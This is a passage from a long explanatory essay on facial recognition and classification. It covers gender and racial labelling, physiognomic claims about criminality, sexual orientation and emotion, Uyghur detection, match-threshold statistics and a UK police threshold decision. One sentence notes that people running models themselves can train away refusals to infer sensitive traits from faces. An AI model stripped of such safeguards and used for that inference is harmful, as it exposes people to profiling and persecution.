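Quaresmini and Zanotti suggest letting people correct the program, as they would correct an acquaintance who used the wrong pronoun. The program displays its guess and gives the person five seconds to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary". If they type nothing, the guess stands. Because the program always accepts the person's answer, anyone could lie to get a benefit. Quaresmini and Zanotti would therefore forbid using gender classifiers to grant or refuse a service, which would rule out Giggle's use of one.

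They raise the obvious objection that companies could just ask people their gender. They answer that companies are deploying these classifiers anyway, and that a correction step is easier to achieve than a ban. This is a reasonable political argument, but they also expect the program to get better at recognising non-binary people as corrections come in, which fits badly with their main premise that nobody can infer gender from a face. A program that learned from the corrections would learn how the non-binary people who use it tend to look, and would then use that appearance to identify other non-binary people.

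Scheuerman's team would prefer companies to drop gender and describe what is visible, such as "long hair" or "make-up". Some companies have moved in this direction. In February 2020 Google told developers that its image-labelling service would replace "man" and "woman" with "person". Its face service already had no gender classifier. IBM left the general facial recognition and analysis market that June. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the features of its Face service that guessed emotion, gender, age, hair and make-up. It still offered face detection and picture-quality checks, and it offered recognition to approved customers. It also kept the withdrawn labels for Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. Amazon kept gender and emotion labels in Rekognition, but its documentation warns that a gender prediction is based on appearance and doesn't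 indicate gender identity.

Removing a label from a product's options doesn't remove the information from its embeddings, as the experiment by Neto and colleagues shows for ethnicity. A customer with access to the embeddings and a few thousand labelled faces could train a classifier to predict the missing label.

### "Asian" in two countries

Face datasets can use the same names for racial categories but sort people into them differently. In *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), Zaid Khan and Yun Fu trained a classifier on the racial labels of each of several datasets and compared how the classifiers sorted the same faces. They found that the datasets used much the same category names for substantially different racial systems, and that some categories were less consistent than others. They also found signs that the categories followed stereotypes and left out ethnic groups that were supposed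 to belong but didn't look as expected.

Official tests also use inconsistent categories. In its border photographs, NIST separates people born in south Asia from people born in east Asia. Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which tested software for the police, used people's self-defined ethnicity and grouped Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi people as Asian. In US police records, the single code "Asian" covers people from both regions.

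Suppose a program fails to match 4 percent of east Asian people and 1 percent of south Asian people. If nine-tenths of the "Asian" group in a British test have south Asian backgrounds, the group's failure rate will be 1.3 percent. If nine-tenths of the "Asian" group in an American test have east Asian backgrounds, the rate will be 3.7 percent. A reader could mistake this difference between the groups for a difference in software. A British result for Asian people therefore doesn't confirm or contradict NIST's finding that most programs confuse east Asian faces unusually often.

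Skin-type scales avoid national categories, but three of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale can apply to people who look white, which leaves three for most of the world. In 2022 Google adopted a ten-tone scale by the sociologist Ellis Monk, which distinguishes more shades of darker skin. Annotators using either scale still judge skin from photographs, and the same person's skin can look pale or dark depending on the camera. Homeland Security's researchers avoided this by using their colour meter. Skin tone also wouldn't separate a Korean from an Italian, so sorting faces by it can't reveal the differences in false positives that NIST found for east Asian faces.

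Neto and colleagues try to avoid sharp boundaries between groups. Of datasets like BUPT-Balancedface, they ask, "How Asian is my Asian sample?" Their classifier gave every photograph a probability for each of the four groups, and they averaged these for each person, so someone might be scored 0.7 Indian and 0.2 African.

First they tested whether the scores mattered for training by removing half of the roughly 7,000 African people from the set and training a new network on the rest.

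| African people kept for training | Accuracy on African faces |
|---|---|
| All of them | 93.4% |
| The 3,500 with the highest scores | 92.8% |
| A random 3,500 | 91.9% |
| The 3,500 with the lowest scores | 90.0% |

The choice made a smaller difference for Indian faces and hardly any for Asian and white faces. So including equal numbers of people from each group doesn't guarantee equal training, which may partly explain why balanced training sets have disappointed.

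Then they tried to balance the whole set by score, repeatedly removing the lowest-scoring person from the group with the lowest average. After they had removed 3,500 of the original 28,000 people, accuracy varied less between the four groups than after 3,500 random removals. Accuracy on African faces was still 93.4 percent, but accuracy on white faces had dropped from 96.7 to 96.1 percent, so much of the gain in fairness came from doing worse on the group with the highest accuracy. After they had removed half the people, accuracy was nearly equal across the four groups but lower for all of them than at the start.

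The scores depend on the old categories more than they appear to, because the classifier learned from the old labels. A low score means that somebody is hard to sort into the category the dataset's makers gave them. Neto and colleagues acknowledge that a high probability shows only that somebody is easy to sort into theirs. Some of the people they remove are mislabelled, though the method also improved fairness after they had corrected the labels. Others look as if they could belong to more than one group. Khan and Fu worried that racial categories push out people who don't fit a stereotype, and this procedure does so deliberately, to treat the groups more equally.

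### The auditor's dilemma

Buolamwini told Congress that labelling faces by race and gender "risks reifying social constructs", meaning that it can make invented categories look natural. She added that it takes away people's power to decide whether and how to identify themselves. But she also called for "thoughtful classification", because nobody can check how software treats a group without first deciding who belongs to it.

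Refusing to label people does more to shield the software from scrutiny than to protect them. Her testimony cites press reports that Uber had deactivated the accounts of transgender drivers after checks on their faces. Those checks ask whether a selfie matches the photograph on file, so the likely fault was a false negative rather than a wrong gender label. She noted that there were no systematic figures on how often recognition software fails transgender or non-binary people. Without a category for them in the test data, Uber could not have known the error rate, and the drivers could not have proved it.

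Careless labels can also hide differences in error rates between groups. Suppose a program misses 10 percent of one group and 1 percent of another group of the same size, and annotators assign one in ten people in each group to the other. An auditor will measure miss rates of 9.1 percent and 1.9 percent, so a tenfold difference will look less than fivefold. If the annotators make most of their mistakes on the same faces as the software, the measured gap can shrink further or grow.

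Choosing the label according to the harm being studied can make the dilemma less severe. To test whether cameras lose detail in dark skin, researchers can measure skin with a colour meter and need no racial labels. If the concern is that false matches will lead police to stop more Black people, the relevant label is whether officers would see someone as Black, and an annotator's guess from a photograph is closer to that than a birthplace is. Measuring misgendering requires asking people their own gender. The method in *Gender Shades* would have counted a trans woman as correctly classified if both the annotators and the program took her for a man.

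Labels made for a fairness audit can also be used later to search for suspects. Buolamwini's testimony cites press reports that IBM used footage from New York police cameras to develop a tool that searched video for people by skin tone. Auditors can limit such reuse by keeping their labels private, but then nobody else can check their work. The researchers no longer share the original portraits of parliamentarians. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that European data protection law now covers many of the images, and offers the answers the companies' systems gave in 2017 instead. Other researchers can recalculate the error rates from those answers, but they can't check the labels against the faces.

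Bultygov and colleagues could correct their similarity scores without using labels, but they still needed four racial groups to check whether the correction worked.

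## Claims to read character, emotion or ethnicity from a face

Some developers train classifiers to predict traits that a photograph doesn't show, such as whether a person is criminal, gay or trustworthy. They use the same method as for gender classifiers, and a high score makes the trait seem visible in the face. The old name for the belief that faces reveal such traits is physiognomy. In Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?*, the psychologist Alexander Todorov recounts that it nearly kept Charles Darwin off the *Beagle*, because the captain thought a man with a nose like his would lack determination. Later in the nineteenth century, when Galton was blending portraits of convicts, the Italian Cesare Lombroso claimed that some people were born criminals and that their faces showed it.

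Nobody keeps a record of who is trustworthy, so researchers ask people to rate how trustworthy faces look and train a program on the ratings. The program then predicts what the average person will think of a face, which is all that Todorov's models of first impressions are meant to do. *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (Spanton and Guest, 2022) criticises a 2020 study whose algorithm scored faces for trustworthiness.

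A network that labels people "criminal" or "gay" can be checked against a fact, but it can still score well for the wrong reason. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, give the example of a training set in which every criminal wears a black hat and everyone else a white one. A network could get every answer right by learning hat colour. The usual test wouldn't expose this, because developers normally test on photographs set aside from the same collection, which would have the same pattern of hats.

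### Criminal faces

The best-known attempt to detect criminals from their faces dates from 2016. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) reprints the study with a defence of it. Wu and Zhang collected identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without beards or scars. They took 1,126 of these from the web and treated the men as law-abiding. The other 730 came from the police. They cropped the pictures to the face, converted them to greyscale and evened out the brightness. Their best program, a neural network, classified 89.5 percent of the men correctly, compared with the 61 percent it would have scored by labelling everyone law-abiding.

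The two groups also differed in how they were photographed. Most of the law-abiding men's pictures were official portraits that organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken for their websites. The police pictures were more like driving licence photographs. Todorov noticed that in the published examples the criminals wore T-shirts and the others wore suits. Wu and Zhang replied that they had cropped out the clothes before training, but a man posing for his firm's website may also have a different expression.

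Wu and Zhang's measurements suggest that the law-abiding men were smiling slightly. The lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth formed a wider angle in these men than in the criminals, and their upper lips were less curved. A slight smile has both effects, according to Calling Bullshit, a website that teaches people to spot bad statistics. Wu and Zhang answered that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, and found the law-abiding faces only "somewhat more relaxed". In saying so, they conceded most of the point, because how relaxed a man looks depends on the occasion.

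Wu and Zhang tested their result by shuffling the labels at random and retraining the network. Accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the network had not simply memorised the faces. But shuffling also breaks the link between a label and the source of the photograph, so the test can't show whether the network had learned to recognise criminals or photo sources. They also added visual noise to mask traces of particular cameras. Accuracy dropped to 77 percent, which suggests that cameras weren't the whole explanation, but noise doesn't remove differences in facial expression.

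The labels were also unreliable. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 were wanted suspects, although the study describes the whole group as convicted. Even a conviction partly reflects how a face strikes other people. Todorov reports that people give harsher sentences to those who look untrustworthy, and Calling Bullshit suggests that the program may have learned which faces get a man convicted. Wu and Zhang later called treating convictions as proof of criminality "a serious oversight". They also had no data on the men's social class, and guessed that controlling for it would lower the program's accuracy.

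A later study by Hashemi and Hall reported 97 percent accuracy but had an even plainer flaw. Its pictures of criminals were all NIST mugshots, scanned from prints with one model of camera, while its pictures of everyone else came from five research collections of photographs of live people. To test the effect of such a difference in sources, Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple program to separate 1,721 NIST mugshots from 1,721 pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild. It was right 95.9 percent of the time, but it also labelled as criminal 63 percent of 689 pictures from FERET, the 1990s collection of volunteers' photographs. While their paper was under review, one of the two researchers behind the 97 percent study told them that it was to be retracted.

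Bowyer and colleagues argue that no better dataset could make it possible to detect criminality from a face. A man might be photographed before he ever thinks of a crime, while he is planning one, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. A developer has to decide which of the five pictures show a criminal, and any answer implies that the man's face either showed criminality from birth or changed at some point. The law also changes, so a marijuana user can stop being a criminal without changing at all. As a fair test, they propose using pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record.

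### Sexual orientation

In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published an analysis of 35,326 pictures of white Americans from a dating website, where users had said whether they were gay or straight. They ran the pictures through an existing recognition network and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings to predict sexual orientation. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, the classifier picked out the gay man 81 percent of the time, and the figure for women was 71 percent. With five pictures of each person, the figures rose to 91 and 83 percent. Human judges working from single pictures were right 61 percent of the time for men and 54 percent for women.

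Wang and Kosinski thought much of the signal lay in the shape of the face. The outline alone gave 75 percent for men and 63 percent for women. They linked this to a theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and how masculine or feminine a face becomes.

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, offered a simpler explanation. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits. Straight women wore more eyeshadow than lesbians, and gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often. Straight men were more likely to have beards and to work outdoors, which would explain why their faces looked darker. Guessing which of two women was lesbian from one question about eyeshadow was 63 percent accurate, and using seven questions was 70 percent accurate, almost as good as the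 network. They also suggested that straight men tend to hold the camera low, which enlarges the chin, while straight women hold it high, so an apparent difference in bone structure could come from the camera angle.

Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work on 20,910 new dating photographs from several countries and added a test that gave the program only a heavily blurred picture.

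| What the guess was based on | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski: one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| Wang and Kosinski: human judges | 61% | 54% |
| Leuner: one photograph | 68% | 77% |
| Leuner: shape of the face only | 62% | 72% |
| Leuner: heavily blurred photograph | 63% | 72% |
| Survey: eyeshadow only | – | 63% |
| Survey: seven questions | – | 70% |
| Survey: height only | – | 51% |

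(Guessing at random would score 50 percent.)

Classifying sexual orientation from photos blurred to little more than their main colours worked as well as classifying it from the shape of the face. In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), Dawei Wang, who is not Kosinski's co-author, masked each picture until only a thin border of background remained. The classifier still beat chance, and it did so even when given only the average brightness of red, green and blue in each picture.

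Some of Leuner's results go against the critics. He found no link between head angle and orientation in his pictures. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had photographed themselves with and without glasses, make-up and beards to look more stereotypically gay or straight, and these changes didn't alter his models' predictions. The test covered only a handful of faces, but it suggests that no single item of grooming explains the result. Leuner leaves open how much of the result is due to face shape and how much to presentation.

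The original data are also disputed. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman relays an anonymous reanalysis of the files Wang and Kosinski posted online, in which the classifier scored below 57 percent. Gelman hadn't checked the reanalysis, and the posted files contain deliberately added noise. Two independent teams found a signal in other photographs, so the main open question is where that signal comes from.

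### What a flag is worth

Suppose 5 percent of people have some trait, and a classifier flags 80 percent of those who have it and clears 80 percent of those who don't. Among 1,000 people, 50 have the trait, and the classifier flags 40 of them. It also wrongly flags 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 230 people it flags, or about 17 percent, have the trait, even though it classifies 80 percent of people correctly.

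Wu and Zhang calculated that, with a crime rate of 0.36 percent, a man whom their program classified as a criminal would have a 4.39 percent chance of being one. They offered the figure as reassurance and opposed any practical use of their method. But the figure is reassuring only if the person reading the program's result also accounts for the crime rate.

A classifier that predicts sexual orientation from faces could do harm even if it makes many errors. In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang imagine 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. When their classifier ranks the men by how likely they are to be gay, 47 of the top 100 are gay, as are nine of the top ten. A government that wanted to persecute gay men could start with those ten, and might not care that one of them wasn't gay.

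### Were the researchers giving a warning?

Kosinski and Wang say they published to alert gay people and lawmakers. They say they used only standard tools that companies and governments already had, and built nothing that could be used to cause harm. Kosinski (2017) wrote in *A Word from the Coauthor about a Recent Peer-Reviewed Study*, "We exposed an existing risk, but played no part in creating it."

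Kosinski and Wang are right that if grooming reveals private traits, people's privacy is still at risk, and Dawei Wang found that blurring or masking a photograph doesn't reliably protect them. There is also a market for such tools. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) describes one product for defence contractors that supposedly detects terrorism, paedophilia and "bingo playing".

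But the people most at risk are those who hide their orientation, and the study didn't test them. Its subjects were openly gay people who had chosen pictures to attract partners. The Facebook pictures that Kosinski and Wang used as a second test also came from openly gay men, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. In an earlier study, human judges were 58 percent accurate on pictures that gay and straight men had posted themselves, and 52 percent accurate on pictures their friends had posted. Software might do better than those judges, but a warning about passport photographs or street cameras needs evidence from tests on those kinds of pictures.

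Kosinski and Wang insist in their *Author Note* that the study "is not about sexual orientation or its origins". Yet in the preprint, as Andrews and colleagues quote it, they claimed "strong support" for the hormone theory of sexual orientation. They also maintain in the note that modern science supports the physiognomists' main claim, that a face to some extent displays character. This goes well beyond a warning about privacy, and Todorov argues that such a claim could encourage a repressive government to try the method on its citizens. The government could do harm even with a detector that didn't work, since the people it wrongly flagged would suffer as well.

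### Emotions

Emotion recognition has a better scientific reputation than criminality detection. Bowyer and colleagues count it among the sound uses of facial analysis, because "known configurations of facial features" correspond to particular emotions. The idea comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who proposed that people everywhere share six basic emotions: happiness, surprise, anger, fear, disgust and sadness. These six, usually with "neutral" added, give engineers a ready list of outputs for a classifier. Like a gender classifier, the program has to pick one, even for a person who feels two of them or something else.

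In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a great deal between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation. Barrett said at the time that people scowl less than 30 percent of the time when angry. A program that recognised every scowl would therefore miss most anger and also flag people who scowl because they are concentrating.

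Training pictures can hide this problem. In early sets such as JAFFE, volunteers acted out the emotions on request, so the expression matched the label by design. Crawford and Paglen object that a picture labelled "angry" shows a woman imitating anger. Later sets used pictures from the web that supposedly showed spontaneous expressions. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) checked about 380 pictures from each of two widely used sets. They judged 46.5 percent of the AffectNet sample and 35.3 percent of the RAF-DB sample to be posed. They counted a picture as posed if, for example, it showed a well-known actor in a scene, a plain studio background, or a smile without raised cheeks. These signs are rough, but even a much lower figure would mean that the sets contain many posed expressions.

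Khan and Stinson then ran two emotion classifiers, one trained on each collection, on pictures of people from seven racial groups. They counted how many of the faces labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were smiling. Of the white faces given these labels, 23.4 percent were smiling, compared with 33 percent of Black, 35.6 percent of East Asian and 37.7 percent of Southeast Asian faces. They conclude that the classifiers are biased against people who aren't white.

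That may be true, but the comparison assumes that people in every group smiled equally often in the test pictures. Suppose a program labels 2 percent of smiling faces and 10 percent of other faces as negative, whatever the person's race. In a group of 1,000 people where 600 are smiling, it will label 12 smiling people and 40 others as negative, so 23 percent of its negative labels will go to smiling faces. In a group of the same size where 750 are smiling, the numbers are 15 and 25, and the share is 37.5 percent. An unbiased program could therefore produce a gap like the one Khan and Stinson found. To settle the matter, they would need to report how often the programs mislabelled smiling faces in each group. The error rate is bad even for white faces, since nearly a quarter of those labelled negative were smiling.

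Critics worry most about employers and police forces buying this software. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, warned about software said to measure "worker engagement" or mental health from faces, according to The Intercept's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Issue Urgent Warning Against Facial Scanning* (2018).

### Detecting Uyghurs

In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) want lawmakers to prohibit physiognomic AI, which they define as software that infers or creates hierarchies of people's body composition, perceived character, capabilities or "protected class status" (membership of a group that discrimination law protects). The definition applies whether or not the software is accurate, so it is more useful than the word "pseudoscience" for ethnicity, which software can often guess from a face.

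In 2019 the trade publication IPVM found marketing material in which the Chinese camera maker Hikvision advertised automatic detection of ethnicity. According to Bowyer and colleagues, the company said its camera could tell Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, from Han Chinese, the country's majority. IPVM reported that Hikvision then took the material down. The same year *The New York Times* reported that police in the city of Sanmenxia had used software 500,000 times in a month to check whether residents were Uyghurs.

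In December 2020 IPVM and *The Washington Post* published a 2018 report on a joint test by the telecoms company Huawei and the facial recognition company Megvii. The functions the system had passed included a "Uyghur alarm". Huawei said this was only a test and nobody had used the function in the real world. Megvii said it didn't design its products to target or label ethnic groups. When reporters found a similar feature at Alibaba's cloud business that month, the company said it was dismayed, that the feature had never left a test environment, and that it had removed ethnic tags from its product.

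A test report doesn't prove that police used the function, so the companies' replies could be true. But they don't explain why the tests included a Uyghur alarm. The Sanmenxia report shows that at least one police force wanted such a function.

Most of the people flagged by a Uyghur detector could be from other groups. Suppose that one passer-by in 1,000 in an eastern Chinese city is Uyghur, and that the detector correctly classifies 95 percent of Uyghurs and 95 percent of everyone else. For every 1,000 people who pass, it will probably flag the one Uyghur and about 50 others. More accurate software would flag fewer of the others, but it would also be more useful for tracking Uyghurs. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare six government systems, including a police data platform in China and facial recognition vans in Britain. They conclude that recording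 protected traits such as ethnicity is one of the features that help governments repress people, and that democracies do it as well as autocracies.

### Personality and job prospects

Companies still claim that a face shows whether someone will be good at a job. The Saturday Evening Post's *Face Value* (2025) reports that start-ups promise to spot terrorists, criminals, gay people and suitable job applicants. HireVue, a recruitment company that Andrews and colleagues list among the sellers of such methods, said in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces.

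Researchers have continued to try to read personality from photographs. Kachur and colleagues had volunteers fill in a personality questionnaire and upload photographs, then trained a network to predict the answers from the pictures. In 2025 the economists Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan, Marina Niessner and Kelly Shue applied this method to LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 business school graduates. The personality scores helped predict the graduates' school rank, pay and promotions.

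The finding doesn't show that the scores measure personality. LinkedIn users choose their portraits, and a graduate with money and good advice may get a better one. Employers also see faces, and Todorov reports that people prefer to vote for politicians who look competent and to invest in people who look trustworthy. If employers pay more to people with a certain look, a program can predict salaries from faces without measuring character. A company that used it to choose staff would repeat other employers' prejudices. Guenzel and colleagues warn that using the scores in hiring could lead to discrimination.

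People can ask general-purpose chatbots that accept pictures such questions without first training a classifier. In 2023, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that could read images, it said it had trained the model to refuse most requests to infer sensitive traits from pictures of people. OpenAI can change this policy, and people who download a model and run it themselves can train such refusals away.

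## The match threshold: how alike is alike enough

The owner of a recognition system chooses its threshold, which sets the balance between false positives and missed matches. A small invented example shows why the owner can't avoid both.

Suppose a program compares eight pairs of photographs. Four pairs show the same person twice and score 0.95, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.76. The other four show different people and score 0.80, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.70, the program finds all four genuine matches and reports one false one. Raising the threshold to 0.82 removes the false match but misses the genuine pair at 0.76. No threshold gets all eight right, because one pair of strangers scores higher than one genuine pair. Only a program that scored the pairs differently could do that.

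### From one comparison to 19 million

The false match rate, *f*, is the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold. Developers can make it tiny, and some readers of NIST's 2019 study asked why such small numbers matter. NIST answers in its slides *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that a search repeats the comparison for every image in the database.

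The chance that one stranger scores below the threshold is 1 − *f*. A search for someone who isn't in the database comes back empty only if all *N* strangers score below it. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of that is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so

P(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

British police can search about 19 million custody images (photographs taken at police stations) in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. If the chance of a false match is one in 100 million for each image compared, a search has about a 17 percent chance of returning at least one wrong person. If the false match rate is ten times higher for one group, that chance is about 85 percent.

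When *N* times *f* is well below 1, the formula gives roughly *N* times *f*. NIST gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against photographs of 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, each visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so the staff will have to look into about five innocent people a day.

The 85 percent figure assumes that the program is as likely to confuse the person with anyone in the database as with a member of their own group. NIST found that two people from different groups were perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely to match falsely than two from the same group, though it had deliberately chosen groups from distant parts of the world. If false matches happen only within a group, the risk depends on how many of its members are in the database as well as on *f*. If a group supplies 5 percent of the 19 million images and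 has an *f* of one in 10 million, a search for one of its members has a 9 percent chance of a false positive. For a majority with 80 percent of the images and an *f* of one in 100 million, the chance is 14 percent, even though the program is ten times less likely to confuse any two of its members.

A bigger difference in *f* can outweigh a difference in group size. NIST's example is a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which *f* is one in 100,000 for women and one in 10 million for men. About 18 percent of searches for women produce a false positive, compared with 0.8 percent of searches for men. NIST predicts the number of false positives by multiplying the number of searches for each group, the number of its members in the database, and its false match rate *f*, which is the only one of the three that is a property of the software.

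The formula doesn't fit every program. NIST's *Implications for 1N* cautions that a significant minority of search programs don't simply compare the probe image with each stored image and sort the results. Some adjust each score according to the other faces in the database. Others organise the database in advance so that a search can skip most of it. With some programs the false positive rate stays roughly constant however large the database grows, and the only way to find out whether a program behaves this way is to test the search itself.

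### NIST's differentials, then and now

In 2019 Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In good-quality photographs from immigration applications, most programs had the highest false positive rates for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and the lowest for people born in eastern Europe. In US mugshots the highest rates were for American Indians. False positive rates were also higher for women than for men, and for children and old people than for the middle-aged.

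The study also explains why earlier research had missed much of this. Almost all real systems use one threshold for everyone, but many researchers had adjusted the threshold for each group until the false positive rates were equal, and then compared the false negative rates. That method hides the difference in false positives, which is the larger of the two.

Some developers, however, submitted accurate search programs with no detectable difference in false positives. Unlike a program that compares only two photographs, a search program can use the rest of the database to check whether a score is unusually high for that sort of face. Bultygov and colleagues later did something similar with crowded embeddings.

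The 2019 figures no longer describe the programs on sale, since NIST keeps testing new ones and publishing the results, but the spread is still wide. NIST's 2025 slides compare two search programs run on the same border photographs. In one, no group's false positive rate was more than three times that of eastern European women. In the other, East Asian women had about 200 times the rate of eastern European women, and West African women about 19 times.

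These ratios partly reflect who was in the test database, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Adjusted for group size, the gap falls from 200 times to about 60 for East Asian women and rises from 19 times to about 50 for West African women. The second program is therefore about equally bad at telling apart women in either group, but the West African women had fewer people in the database to be confused with.

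For comparisons between two photographs, the slides name one program as an example, made by the company Innovatrics. At a threshold meant to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, it falsely matched two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, and two different Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72.

Vendors have begun to advertise the error rate for the group on which they do worst. Paravision's *A Critical Choice* reports that the company's highest false match rate for any group was 0.00086, or about 1 in 1,200. Among the 25 programs that NIST ranked best at recognising the same person in two photographs, the worst had a rate more than 24 times higher, or at least 1 in about 50. Companies choose comparisons that flatter them, and this one dates from June 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight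 against biometric bias*. But the numbers come from NIST's table, and they show that a program can be among the best at recognising the same person and still be very bad at telling apart people in some groups.

NIST recommends that owners set the threshold for whichever group has the most false positives. This keeps everyone's false positive rate at or below the target, though it also causes more missed matches for everyone. Setting a separate threshold for each group would avoid those extra misses, but NIST points out that a system usually can't adjust to the person in the photograph. It would first have to guess the person's race and sex, which raises problems of its own.

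### The British police database under test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan, the program that police use to search the Police National Database. With their consent, the laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from a police youth organisation. It hid one posed picture of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody images of some 116,000 people, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. Then it searched for the volunteers using their other photographs, including selfies and pictures taken outdoors on a phone. To measure false positives, it removed the volunteer's own picture from the database and searched again.

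With no threshold, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory's results by threshold show that problems arise when somebody has to decide whether the top face is similar enough to be that person.

| Threshold | Found: everyone | Found: Black men | Found: white men | False positives: everyone | False positives: Black women | False positives: white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
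| 0.90 | 91.9% | 83.0% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 97.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches with photographs of Black women returned a wrong person 9.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for white women. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false positives for every group, but the program then found only 83.0 percent of Black men, compared with 90.5 percent of white men.

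The sample was small, with 60 Black women and about ten photographs of each. If one woman looks like somebody in the database, most of her searches may go wrong. The laboratory gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the 9.9 percent rate, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 15 percent. For white women the standard error is 0.1 points, but with 82 women and roughly 800 searches, a rate of 0.1 percent probably means a single false positive. The difference between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance. The ratio of about 100 that newspapers reported is much less certain, and it also depends on the threshold. It falls to 12 at a threshold of 0.75 and to 5 at 0.70.

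At a threshold of 0.90, the standard errors are 2.9 points for Black men and 1.5 for white men, so that gap is less certain than the false positive gap, though the difference between Black and white people overall is statistically significant. The false positive rate also varied by age. At 0.80 it was 5.2 percent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 percent for those over 41.

The program seems to have different faults for Asian and Black people. Its scores for Asian people are mostly shifted upwards, as in the invented example in the section on encoding. At 0.85 it found 99.2 percent of Asian people and had false positives in 0.2 percent of their searches, close to the 98.7 percent and 0.04 percent for white people at 0.80. So a slightly higher threshold for Asian faces would nearly close the gap. The program is worse at telling Black people apart, and no choice of threshold can fix that. Their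 false positive rate was still 0.6 percent at 0.85 and reached zero only at 0.90, where the program found 86.9 percent of them.

The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test one. If Cognitec's program follows the formula, a false positive rate of 0.2 percent among 180,000 images becomes roughly 20 percent among 19 million, and 2.7 percent becomes 94 percent. Those figures are probably too high, because two-thirds of the people in the test database were Black or Asian, which is not true of the people British police arrest. The zero rates at a threshold of 0.90 are also uncertain, because the laboratory ran only 3,914 searches and could easily have missed a rate of one in 5,000. In a database a hundred times larger, that rate would become about 2 percent.

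### The month of the higher threshold

The Home Office published these results in December 2025, but police chiefs had known about the problem since September 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing policy between forces. The chiefs had learned that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered the threshold raised to a level that greatly reduced the bias.

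The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The council acknowledged in its papers that the higher threshold had reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but wrote that it "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". It reported that forces said "a once effective tactic" was now returning "results of limited benefit".

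The fall from 56 to 14 percent is weaker evidence for the forces than it appears, because it counts all possible matches and the published figures don't show how many were the right person. Police now run 25,000 searches a month, so the difference is about 10,500 searches a month. The higher threshold saved officers a lot of wasted work if most of those would have returned only strangers, but it let many offenders go unidentified if most would have returned the right person.

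The laboratory's test gives some reason to take the forces' complaint seriously. Even at 0.90 the program found 92 percent of the volunteers, but their pictures were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Frames from security cameras are often far worse, so a threshold that misses 8 percent of genuine matches in the laboratory could miss many more in practice. Police could have settled this by checking how many of a few hundred lost leads were correct. Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias.

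The Home Office defends the system, saying that at the setting police use, the program returns the right person in over 99 percent of searches if that person is in the database. It also says the program wrongly includes some groups more often only "in a limited set of circumstances". Results are intelligence, not evidence. A trained user and then an investigating officer must compare the faces and look for other evidence before anyone acts. After the test, police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system.

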